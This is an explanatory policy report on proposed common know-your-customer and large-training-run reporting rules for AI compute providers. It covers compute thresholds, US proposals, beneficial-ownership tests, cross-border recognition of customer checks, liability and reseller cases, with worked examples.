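# Common Customer-Verification and Training-Run Reporting Rules for AI Compute Providers Across Countries

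## Why governments want to know who rents large AI clusters

Under proposals for common rules, companies that rent out large AI computing clusters would verify their customers' identities and report very large training runs to a public authority, following much the same rules in many countries. The idea comes from banking, where the law has long required banks to know who their customers are. No international agreement of this kind appears to be in force as of December 2026, but there are national rules, national proposals and researchers' sketches of how these might fit together.

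### Compute, clusters and training runs

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres and link into clusters so that they can work on a single job. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes AI's computing needs as so heavy that running a private data centre is impractical for most developers, so they rent. A compute provider is a company that gives others access to computing power, usually a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

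Renting a cluster is a fairly ordinary commercial transaction. The developer signs a contract for a number of chips for a fixed period, or starts with a small order and adds to it later. The chips stay in the provider's building, and the developer's engineers connect over the internet, load their data and software, and start the job. The engineers, the chips and the provider's headquarters may each be in a different country, which causes much of the difficulty in regulating the business.

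Governments are most interested in training runs, the jobs in which an AI model learns from data. A model is largely a very long list of numbers, which the computers adjust repeatedly during training until the model's outputs fit the data well. The developer can then use the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which engineers call inference. The finished model is a file that its owner can copy and take elsewhere, so if a government learns of a dangerous training run only after it ends, closing the customer's account may achieve very little.

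Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip performs each second. The two connect in a simple way:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak actually reached × running time in seconds

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and on average the chips reach 40 per cent of it. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These numbers are invented, but a provider would already have most of the real ones, because cloud companies bill for chips by the hour. It is least likely to know exactly what share of their peak speed the chips reach. Egan and Heim emphasised that a provider can roughly estimate how much compute a customer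 has used without looking at the customer's data or code.

Governments can use the number of operations in a training run, measured in FLOP, to decide where to look first, because developers have generally obtained more capable models by using more compute. According to figures that Egan and Heim cite, the compute used in leading training runs rose by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and the early 2020s. The count is a rough measure, as they acknowledge, and a poor guide to what a government will find when it looks. Some specialised models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons although they need little compute, and better algorithms let developers reach the same result with fewer operations.

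### From the bank to the cloud

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify a customer, verify that identity and assess the risk of serving that customer. For US banks, these rules come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act. If a new customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. The bank investigates further where the risk looks high. After the account opens, the bank must keep monitoring the customer and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a unit of the US Treasury.

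Reporting rules have worked less well in banking than the procedure suggests. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators left the rules largely unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid them. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers who wanted to avoid a report split their money into smaller sums and spread them over several accounts or days. US law now treats this practice, called structuring, as a crime in itself. The system is also expensive, and Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial-crime compliance cost $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022.

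Microsoft brought the idea into the AI debate in 2023, when it called for a know-your-customer programme in its report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. That October, Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, developed the suggestion into a scheme for the US government. They noted that no US law at the time required cloud providers to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

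One weakness of the analogy is that a bank's report on money laundering is meant to help the authorities find criminals, whereas training a very large AI model is generally lawful, and well-known companies do most of it. Reports on large training runs would mostly give governments information about lawful activity they want to understand. This makes the reports harder to justify to customers, especially when they are sent to another country.

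### Two purposes that pull apart

Governments want these checks for two reasons. The first is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but when Egan and Heim wrote, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still rent time on the same chip through the cloud. A US rule of November 2026 deals with this kind of remote access. The second reason is oversight. A government may want to know when any developer, in any country, is training a model at or beyond the current frontier, and to know early enough to ask questions about it.

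Egan and Heim wanted one scheme to serve both purposes, and their argument against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers shows how the two can support each other. An exported chip can't be recalled, and its new owner can add it to a larger cluster unseen. A cloud provider, by contrast, keeps the chips, can see how much compute a customer is using, and can cut off access at any time. The diversion of physical chips was still a concern three years later. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm named Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

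Export control and oversight call for different checks. Export control depends on nationality and ownership. The provider compares names with a government list, and even a small order is a problem if the customer has a restricted parent company. For oversight, the size of the order matters more than nationality, so the customers of greatest interest include American companies that export rules would not cover.

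These reasons also call for different responses when a check raises a concern. An export-control officer will want the provider to refuse service, whereas an official tracking frontier development may prefer that the customer stay where it can be monitored. A refused customer may move to a provider that reports to nobody, which would defeat oversight. Egan and Heim had a similar concern about a blanket ban, which they thought would push China towards its own chips or towards access elsewhere.

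Officials within one government can settle such conflicts case by case, but this is harder between governments because they disagree about which countries are the threat. China could conceivably join a system that counts large training runs everywhere, including American ones, but it has little reason to help run one whose main function is to keep chips from Chinese companies. Which countries would join a common system therefore depends largely on whether it is meant for export control or oversight.

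### The limits of one country's rule

The United States has a reasonable case for acting alone. Most cloud providers are American, the country has great influence over the supply of chips, and Egan and Heim expected a high threshold to affect only a few customers at a few companies. They therefore thought a domestic scheme could have broad reach, but they called consistent international standards essential to its long-term effectiveness.

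The simplest reason for common rules is that customers can move. A developer that doesn't want to answer an American provider's questions can rent from a data centre under another country's law, and if enough customers do so, the country with stricter rules loses revenue and information about them. A cloud company that asks for ownership records and the purpose of a project competes with companies that ask only for payment, and some governments may see light rules as a way to attract data centres.

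Customers can also split their work to stay below a reporting threshold. Suppose providers must report any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. If a developer divides the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run described above equally among four providers, each supplies about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and none would have to report it. This resembles structuring, in which bank customers split deposits to avoid reports, but it is harder because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly and distance slows that exchange. It is easier to split the work over time, by training for a few weeks with one provider, saving the half-trained model, and resuming with the next. Only someone who could combine the four providers' records would notice. Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information for this purpose, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors. If the four providers were in four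 countries, their governments would have to share information too.

A common system would need four parts to close these gaps. Providers would check who is renting the compute and who owns or controls that customer. A threshold would set the amount of compute above which the duties begin. Providers would report large customers and training runs to a government, which might pass the information to an international agency. Reviews would test whether each member country enforces the rules, like those the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, conducts for its anti-money-laundering standards.

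### International talks in late 2026

Politicians and AI companies talked a good deal about international AI safety in the second half of 2026, but very little of that discussion concerned cloud companies.

The most prominent government initiative is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November 2026. The UK hopes to agree it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. The compact would rest on four guardrails (UK Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

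The announcement does not mention compute providers or customer checks. It mentions data centres only in connection with a domestic cyber-security bill that would bring them under rules on defending against attacks and reporting them. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could still include customer checks, which would be one practical way to keep powerful AI from bad actors. Britain is unlikely to introduce its own rule first, because the government is putting international agreement ahead of dedicated domestic legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

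In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including senior executives, had made a broader request in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The full text, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, names no particular tool and does not mention compute providers or customer checks. But countries cannot pace training runs that they do not know about. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency about frontier training and also to build the capacity for international coordination that countries can verify. Records from compute providers could help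 with both.

The proposals in the US Congress are more concrete, but they seem to focus on AI developers rather than compute providers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The comparison mentions no duties on compute providers or customer checks in any of the three, though it may omit minor clauses. The sponsors' own descriptions also focus on developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the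 SAFE AI Act as a set of requirements for frontier labs. The original FRONTIER Act determined which developers it covered by their spending on AI research and development, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte, its co-sponsor.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this subject. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to require companies to follow limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to measure. If the center ever set a compute limit in FLOP, it would need a way to check developers' figures, and compute providers' billing records would be an obvious source.

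All three bills nonetheless start with the developer. This is the more direct route for companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which the regulator already knows and can contact. It works less well for a developer that the regulator has never heard of, or one that operates through a shell company abroad. A check by the compute provider could reveal such a developer, if the provider's country requires such checks.

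## What a common customer check would ask and verify

A customer check consists mostly of paperwork, which includes forms, company registers, lists of restricted firms, and a customer file that must be kept up to date. Two texts describe the steps in useful detail. Egan and Heim list possible requirements for customers at the frontier of AI development. The other text is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. It would have required each American cloud company to run a "customer identification program".

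### What starts the check

Egan and Heim would start the check at a compute threshold. In most cases the provider would know at once that an order was large enough, because a developer who needs thousands of scarce chips has to reserve them in advance. For customers who start small and keep adding, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold before the provider finished the check, the provider would cut off access.

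Those warnings may leave little time for checks. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, the customer uses about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the first warning comes after roughly two weeks, the second on day 24, and the customer reaches the threshold on day 29. The provider therefore has about two weeks after the first warning, which is enough to confirm a company's registration but perhaps not to trace its owners through three countries.

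The 2024 proposal set no size threshold for identity checks and covered every account, including free trials, at any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. Providers would have collected basic details from everyone, including Americans, to determine who was foreign, but verified only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.

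A common international check would have to cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. If every country verified only foreigners, developers who rented from a provider at home would go unverified, and many of the largest training runs are done this way.

### Identity and verification

The provider would first ask the customer to identify itself. Under Egan and Heim's list, a company would give its name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, articles of association and tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key personnel and all beneficial owners, it would also give aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number.

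The Commerce Department's minimum list was shorter: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer uses the account. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The two lists differ partly because they were meant to identify different kinds of customers. Payment details and internet addresses help investigators trace a hacker who rents a server for a week, while articles of association are more useful for checking a company that wants a large cluster.

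Next, the provider checks the answers. Egan and Heim would have it consult government registries at home and abroad. The proposed rule would let each provider choose its own method, with or without documents, as long as it could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. That flexibility suits a varied industry, but two providers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Countries that wanted to rely on each other's checks would probably need to agree on a minimum set of documents.

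### Purpose, resellers and risk

The provider then asks, in general terms, what the compute is for. Egan and Heim admit the answer is hard to verify. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work, and some sell "confidential compute", which makes looking technically impossible. A stated purpose is still useful as a baseline. If a customer says it will run a finished model for its users and then doubles its order, the provider has a reason to ask again.

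A customer may also rent the compute to someone else. Egan and Heim propose that the provider look into such arrangements where relevant. The proposed rule was stricter about foreign resellers, which buy American cloud services and sell them on. An American provider could deal only with resellers that ran an equivalent identification programme, and would have to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If there was evidence that a reseller had failed to maintain or carry out its programme, the provider would have 30 days to end the relationship.

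However, foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not have counted as US providers. An American company's Irish subsidiary, for example, could have sold its own services without running the programme. Under a common standard, Ireland would apply the same check to the subsidiary directly.

With the answers in hand, the provider rates the risk. Egan and Heim suggest that it report a customer to the government if the customer matches a "high-risk" profile. The profile might include:

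- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies and organisations that face export restrictions;
- owners, board members or managers with strong ties to a "country of concern", or large flows of data to or from one;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a home country on the Financial Action Task Force's high-risk list, which in August 2023 meant North Korea, Iran and Myanmar;
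- a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

Any government could use the last of these. The first two depend on American foreign policy, so governments that adopted a common standard including them would in effect be agreeing to enforce that policy. Some of the ties are also weak evidence. Egan and Heim count a manager's current affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, but many scientists have such affiliations for ordinary reasons.

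### After the decision

A provider needs a procedure for customers it can't verify. Under the 2024 proposal, it might refuse to open the account, or allow access under closer monitoring while it kept trying to verify the customer. It would state in its written programme when it would close the account and how a legitimate customer who had failed the check could correct the problem. A provider that knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer was training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks would report the customer's identity and the existence of the training run to the department.

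Checks would continue for as long as the service did. Egan and Heim would have providers watch for new contracts that bring a customer over the threshold and for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. They would also have providers record both refusals and approvals, which could help an investigator follow a customer from one provider to the next. The proposed rule would have required providers to keep identity records for at least two years after someone last used the account or the provider closed it. It would also have required them to certify each year that their programmes were up to date and to state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

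None of this appears to have become law. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. There is no sign since then of a final rule or a formal withdrawal. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not mention the proposed rule in a 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's regulatory plans, but the summary covers only rules that affect trade.

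The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. Its basic identity checks came from a presidential order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and its reseller checks and AI-training reports came from one that Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his own could still support a narrower rule.

### Three tests of ownership

After identifying a company, a provider still has to decide whose company it is. US rules and proposals contain three tests for this, and a common standard would have to choose one or combine them.

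The first test is for identifying a customer's beneficial owners, and it does not forbid anything. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the customer, or who exercised "substantial control" over it. Egan and Heim use the same definition, which they take from US financial rules.

The second looks for a company on an export restriction list. The US Affiliates Rule, which the Commerce Department published in September 2025, would extend the restrictions on listed companies to any company in which they own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. The department suspended the rule that November for one year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The department's regulatory plans include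 a final version of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The third test is where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of the size of the parent's stake or whether the parent is on any list. The United States adopted this test for remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US rule applies to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

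### A Singapore company with two shareholders

Suppose a company registered and managed in Singapore wants to rent the 10,000-chip cluster. A Chinese investment fund, which is not on any restricted list, owns 30 per cent of the company. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns the other 70 per cent, and the provider does not know who owns the holding company.

On these facts, the provider has no clear reason to stop the order under any of the three tests. The fund holds more than 25 per cent, but the first test concerns individuals, so the provider must look for the people behind the fund. The second test does not apply to the fund because it is unlisted and holds less than half the shares. The customer's headquarters are in Singapore, and its ultimate parent is presumably the Cayman company or somebody above it. The result depends on who the unidentified owners are, as four invented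 cases show.

| Who owns the Cayman company | A person with 25 per cent or substantial control | 50 per cent owned by listed companies | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unlisted company based in Shenzhen | Provider must identify the people behind the Shenzhen company | Not restricted | Restricted |
| A listed company based in Dubai | Provider must identify the people behind the Dubai company | Restricted | Not restricted |
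| One unlisted Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Provider must identify that person | Not restricted | Depends on how the rule defines a shell company's headquarters |
| Three unrelated German investors with equal shares | Nobody behind the Cayman company reaches 25 per cent | Not restricted | Not restricted, unless managers run the holding company from China |

In the German case, each investor owns a third of the Cayman company, which owns 70 per cent of the customer, so each indirectly owns 23.3 per cent of the customer. To reach the 25 per cent threshold through only one of the customer's shareholders, a person would need about 36 per cent of the Cayman company or about 83 per cent of the Chinese fund. An owner who knows the threshold can therefore stay below it by adding partners. The provider then has to judge who has substantial control, which is a vaguer test. It would need to see shareholder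 agreements and learn who appoints the directors and who can veto decisions.

The result of the 50 per cent test also depends on how indirect stakes are counted. Suppose the Chinese fund were on a restricted list and also secretly owned 30 per cent of the Cayman company. Multiplying along the chain would add 21 per cent to the fund's direct 30 per cent stake in the customer, for a total of 51 per cent. If the rule counted indirect stakes only when held through companies in which the fund has a majority, the total would stay at 30 per cent and the customer would pass. Unless the standard set out the method, two countries could apply the same 50 per cent test to this customer and reach different results.

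The provider's remaining work is much the same under any of the three tests. It needs the Cayman company's register of shareholders, the names of the people who manage and finance the fund, and some evidence of where the holding company's decisions are made. If the customer will not supply these, the provider has to decide how to treat an unknown owner. For unclear funding, Egan and Heim suggest that the customer might have to explain the source or lose access. Applying the same rule to unclear ownership would settle more cases than choosing between the three tests, because the company that arranged its ownership this way would have to prove who owns it.

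A common standard might also leave the tests to national law. Providers would record each customer's chain of ownership, up to the people who ultimately own it, and each government would apply its own restrictions to that record. Countries could then agree on the facts about a customer even if they disagreed about whether to refuse it.

### How heavy the burden would be

Egan and Heim expected the checks to cost little. They suggested an initial threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models had reached that level in 2023. Customers who spend tens of millions of dollars usually negotiate with a sales team, and the provider may already check that they can pay. These customers will also have ownership documents ready, because their banks ask for them.

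This argument is persuasive for a high threshold, but the threshold has to keep rising. Egan and Heim reported that training requirements were doubling every six to twelve months. Three years at that pace would multiply them by 8 to 64, so a threshold fixed at the GPT-4 level would probably apply to many more developers by now.

The industry's complaints in 2024 were about a much broader rule. Its proposed definitions included rented virtual servers, proxy services, and the networks that store copies of websites close to their visitors. A small firm that hosts online shops would have had to identify its customers even though none of them could train a large AI model on its machines. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that it had "grave concerns" about harm to a wide range of companies and to internet users worldwide. The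 Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil-liberties group, warned that all these providers would hold sensitive information that could attract attackers.

The department was unsure how many firms the rule would affect. Its Bureau of Industry and Security estimated between 25 and 1,837 firms, with a total annual cost of between $270,672 and $171.7 million, or roughly $11,000 per firm at the low end and $93,000 at the high end. The high estimate includes all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, though the department said most of them probably do not resell cloud services. Neither estimate includes the costs of foreign resellers, which the department could not count but an international standard would have to include.

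Some critics doubted that the checks would work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) called the proposed solutions ineffective. In an earlier consultation, other commenters had said that skilled attackers would evade identity checks. That objection is serious where someone can rent a server for a few dollars under a false name, but weaker where a customer must reserve thousands of chips, sign a contract and pay tens of millions of dollars. Even such a large customer can still hide its owners.

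Egan and Heim saw a way to combine the two approaches, with light checks for all cloud customers and full checks only for those above the frontier threshold. A common standard for large training runs may not need even the light checks, and dropping them would answer most of the hosting companies' complaint. The full check would take far longer than the average of 20 minutes that the Commerce Department allowed for identifying, verifying and recording each customer. A compliance officer might need weeks to check the Singapore company, with much of that time spent waiting for documents from the Cayman Islands.

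## Accepting another country's customer check

A provider may spend weeks tracing a customer's owners. If the customer then rents a cluster in another country, the provider there can either repeat the work or accept the first provider's result. Mutual recognition allows the second option because the government there has decided that the first country's checks are good enough. No two countries appear to have such an arrangement for compute, although banks, customs offices and data regulators have long experience with similar ones.

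Suppose Japan were considering whether to accept Irish customer checks. The Japanese government would compare Ireland's rules with its own and look at how well the Irish authorities enforce them. If it judged them equivalent, a provider in Japan could use the file that a provider in Ireland had compiled when verifying the same customer under Irish law, and skip the questions already answered in it. Japanese law would also have to specify who is liable if the file is wrong. The arrangement would be mutual if Ireland accepted Japanese checks on the same terms.

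*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four jobs that compute providers could do for regulators: securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Accepting another country's customer check could help with record-keeping and verification. Enforcement is harder to share, because few governments would let a foreign company decide whom their own providers must serve or refuse.

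### What one bank may take from another

Banks have the most detailed rules for relying on another firm's customer check. The Financial Action Task Force's rules are in *Recommendation 17*, as published by its Caribbean sister body, CFATF. Countries may let a bank rely on another firm to verify the customer's identity, identify the beneficial owner, and understand what the customer wants the account for. The bank must still do its own ongoing monitoring of the customer.

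The bank must obtain the information immediately and make sure that the other firm will supply copies of the documents without delay on request. It must also be satisfied that an authority regulates, supervises or monitors the other firm, and that the firm has measures to meet the rules on customer checks and record-keeping. Governments should consider a country's level of risk before they let banks rely on firms there.

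A bank that relies on another firm's check remains ultimately responsible if the check is wrong. The bank therefore has a strong reason to choose its partners carefully, but it may also repeat any part of a check it doubts, which limits the savings. *FC-1.11 Reliance on Third Parties for Customer Due Diligence*, a rule in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook, also requires a contract that spells out the other firm's obligations. Such a contract might let the bank recover its losses, but the bank would still answer to its regulator.

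Reliance differs from outsourcing. A bank that outsources customer checks tells the contractor which procedures to follow and controls how it carries them out. In a reliance arrangement, the other firm usually has its own relationship with the customer and has applied its own procedures. A cloud company can already hire an identity-checking firm without a treaty. It needs recognition only to use a check that another provider made for its own purposes under another country's law.

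The task force allows easier terms within a single financial group. If the group applies a group-wide programme and an authority supervises it at group level, regulators may treat the conditions on documents and supervision as met. Hyperscalers would probably find this the most attractive part of the model. Amazon, for example, could verify a customer once in Dublin and reuse the file in Osaka and Virginia. But the CFATF text gives the home authority a role in understanding the group's controls, and for the largest clouds that authority would be American. Ireland and Japan would still have a say as host countries but would depend heavily on US supervision.

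### Data, cargo and company numbers

The European Union's adequacy decisions show how much can depend on the first step, judging another country's rules equivalent. The European Commission examines whether a country outside the EU protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. If it does, European companies can send data there without a separate safeguard for each transfer. The EU's highest court struck down two of these arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. American companies that had followed the rules lost their legal basis for receiving the data because of their government's actions. A recognition deal for compute would need a transition period so that, if a court or government withdrew recognition, providers would not have to verify all their foreign customers again at once.

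Governments can also withdraw recognition for political reasons. In 2019 the European Commission let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse while it was pressing Switzerland to accept a wider treaty. The lapse had little to do with the quality of Swiss supervision. A country whose data-centre industry relied on recognition from a larger partner could face the same pressure.

Under trusted-trader schemes, a customs authority vets companies that ship goods often by checking their records and security and usually visiting their premises. The EU and the United States have recognised each other's trusted traders since 2012. A recognised company's cargo gets a lower risk score and fewer inspections, but either side can still open any container. This is a sensible model for a first agreement on compute because a government gives up very little control. A customer whose check is recognised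 abroad might wait two days for a cluster instead of six weeks, and the second provider could still ask any questions it wanted.

The United States has applied a similar idea to data centres themselves. According to *Export license exception expanded*, the Commerce Department opened its "validated end-user" programme to data centres in certain countries. Once a data centre meets strict security requirements, American exporters can ship chips to it under a general authorisation, without a licence for each shipment. However, the US government judges the foreign data centre itself and does not accept a foreign government's judgement of it.

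The Legal Entity Identifier instead shares facts about a customer without saying whether the customer passed a check. It is a 20-character code for a company or other legal entity. The G20 promoted it after the 2008 financial crisis so that regulators could tell which firms were behind which trades. An accredited issuer checks the company's details against official registers and publishes them. The record can also name the direct and ultimate parents that include the company in their consolidated accounts. If every provider recorded this code, Irish and Japanese regulators would at least know when they were dealing with the same customer, even if it used different trading names or alphabets.

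The code would solve only part of the problem with the Singapore company and its unknown Cayman owner. It records parent companies as defined by accounting rules, not beneficial owners, and a fund with a 30 per cent stake may not appear because it does not consolidate the company's accounts. Companies can also decline to name a parent for certain reasons, including legal obstacles. A provider would still need to ask for the shareholder register.

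### One customer in Ireland, Japan and the United States

To see how these models might work together, suppose that a common standard is in force and a company registered in Dublin rents 500 chips from an Irish provider. The company expects to order far more later, so the provider does the full check immediately. The file records the whole chain of ownership, which ends with an unlisted company based in Shenzhen. Suppose also that nothing in Irish or EU law bars such a customer, and the provider approves it.

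The company then asks a provider in Osaka for 10,000 chips. The Japanese provider can take the identity and ownership records from the Irish file, but it must ask about the purpose again because the earlier answer concerned a much smaller cluster. Suppose also that the company is not on any Japanese restricted list and that Japanese law does not bar the provider from serving it.

But if the chips are American designs, US export law still applies to them in Osaka. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly their speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule can require a licence anywhere in the world when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose ultimate parent is based in China. This includes data centres that switch to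 such a use after the chips arrive. The 500 chips in Ireland come to about 8 million TPP, if they are like those in the earlier example and work with 16-bit numbers. The order in Osaka comes to 160 million, so the Japanese provider may need a US licence even though the Irish check was correct and Japan accepted it.

Next the company tries a provider in Virginia. The American provider can use the same ownership records, but it must apply US export and sanctions law to them, and Ireland's approval does not affect the result. It could not do this if the Irish file contained only the word "verified", or only a statement that no individual held 25 per cent. The full ownership chain is especially valuable because of US export guidance. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) says exporters should analyse ultimate beneficial ownership to find Chinese headquarters,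 wherever the customer operates.

Sanctions lists cause the same difficulty, but more severely. Each government keeps its own list, and some object to enforcing another's. An EU law, the blocking statute, forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The statute does not cover chips, but it suggests the EU would be very unlikely to agree in advance to treat every future US listing as grounds for refusal. This is another reason to share only the facts about a customer and leave refusals to national law.

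Files also go out of date. If the Shenzhen company had bought the Dublin company in May, a file from January would show the old owners. The Irish provider would have to update the file while it still served the customer, but once the account closed it would have little reason to follow the company's ownership. Under a rule like the banking one, the Japanese provider would therefore have to monitor its customer itself. The standard could help by putting an expiry date on each file and requiring a provider that learns of a change to tell everyone who relied on its check.

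### Who is liable for a wrong check

Suppose the Irish provider missed the Shenzhen parent because the customer gave it a forged extract from a Luxembourg register. Under the banking model, the Osaka provider would have to answer to the Japanese authorities. It could claim damages from the Irish provider if their contract allowed it, and the Irish supervisor could punish a careless check. The US remote-access rule applies where somebody has "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in US export law includes being aware that the use is highly probable. A provider that relied in good faith on a convincing file would have some defence, but much less if it had ignored payments from Shenzhen.

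Leaving all the liability with the second provider protects the public but discourages that provider from accepting the first provider's check. A fine for wrongly accepting one customer could cost far more than the weeks of work saved. Making the first provider liable for everything would discourage it from sharing the check. The Irish company earned money from only 500 chips, but it would bear the risk of a 10,000-chip cluster that it never sees, for a competitor's benefit. It would probably refuse to share the file, or charge so much that the Japanese provider would redo the check instead.

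A compromise would protect the second provider if it obtained the documents, checked that the file was current and found no warning signs. The first provider would be liable for negligence in its own work but not for how another company later used the file. In some cases, a skilled forger would deceive both providers and neither would be at fault. Governments may find that hard to accept for very large training runs. They could keep recognition for ordinary large orders and require a fresh ownership check for the few customers doing frontier training runs, who can best tolerate the delay.

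### When the customer is a reseller

An accurate customer check can still miss the company that the customer is acting for. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips at a YTL data centre in Johor, Malaysia, on behalf of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If the report is right, a check on the data centre's direct customer could have stopped after confirming that Speedmatrix was a properly registered Malaysian company. A foreign provider relying on that check would not have learned about Alibaba.

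Recognition of another country's customer check would have to cover the company that actually uses the compute. A reseller would pass on its own customer's file, and each additional reseller would add another firm to trust. If any of them operated in a country without supervision, the file should no longer be recognised, and the provider would have to check the final customer directly. Developers that own their data centres would be checking themselves, and a foreign government would have little reason to accept the result. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not escape the rules by classing its computing as internal use.

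Governments would also have to help each other when a check goes wrong, and the investigations of Megaspeed are not encouraging. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, faces American, Singaporean and Malaysian inquiries and has denied circumventing US controls. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations despite repeated requests. The complaint chiefly concerned another case, involving the American server supplier Super Micro.

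AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had likewise not yet received evidence that tenants of Malaysian data centres had traded or re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and that he wanted to see shipping manifests before accusing anyone. If close partners find it this hard to exchange evidence about server shipments, a recognition agreement would need firm deadlines for handing over customer files.

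### The law in allied countries

The larger obstacle for now is that most allied countries have no customer check to recognise. No law in the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates appears to require compute providers in general to verify customers who want large AI clusters.

The EU and South Korea have binding AI laws, but the duties fall mainly on companies that develop AI models or offer AI products. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for very large models. Both laws use compute thresholds, so regulators could use a provider's records to check what a developer tells them. Japan's 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and carries no penalties. Britain has no general AI statute, and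 its pending cyber-security bill aims to protect data centres from attack. The nearest equivalent in the Emirates is a deal with the United States for a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two governments announced in May 2025. The deal included control over who could use the campus's compute.

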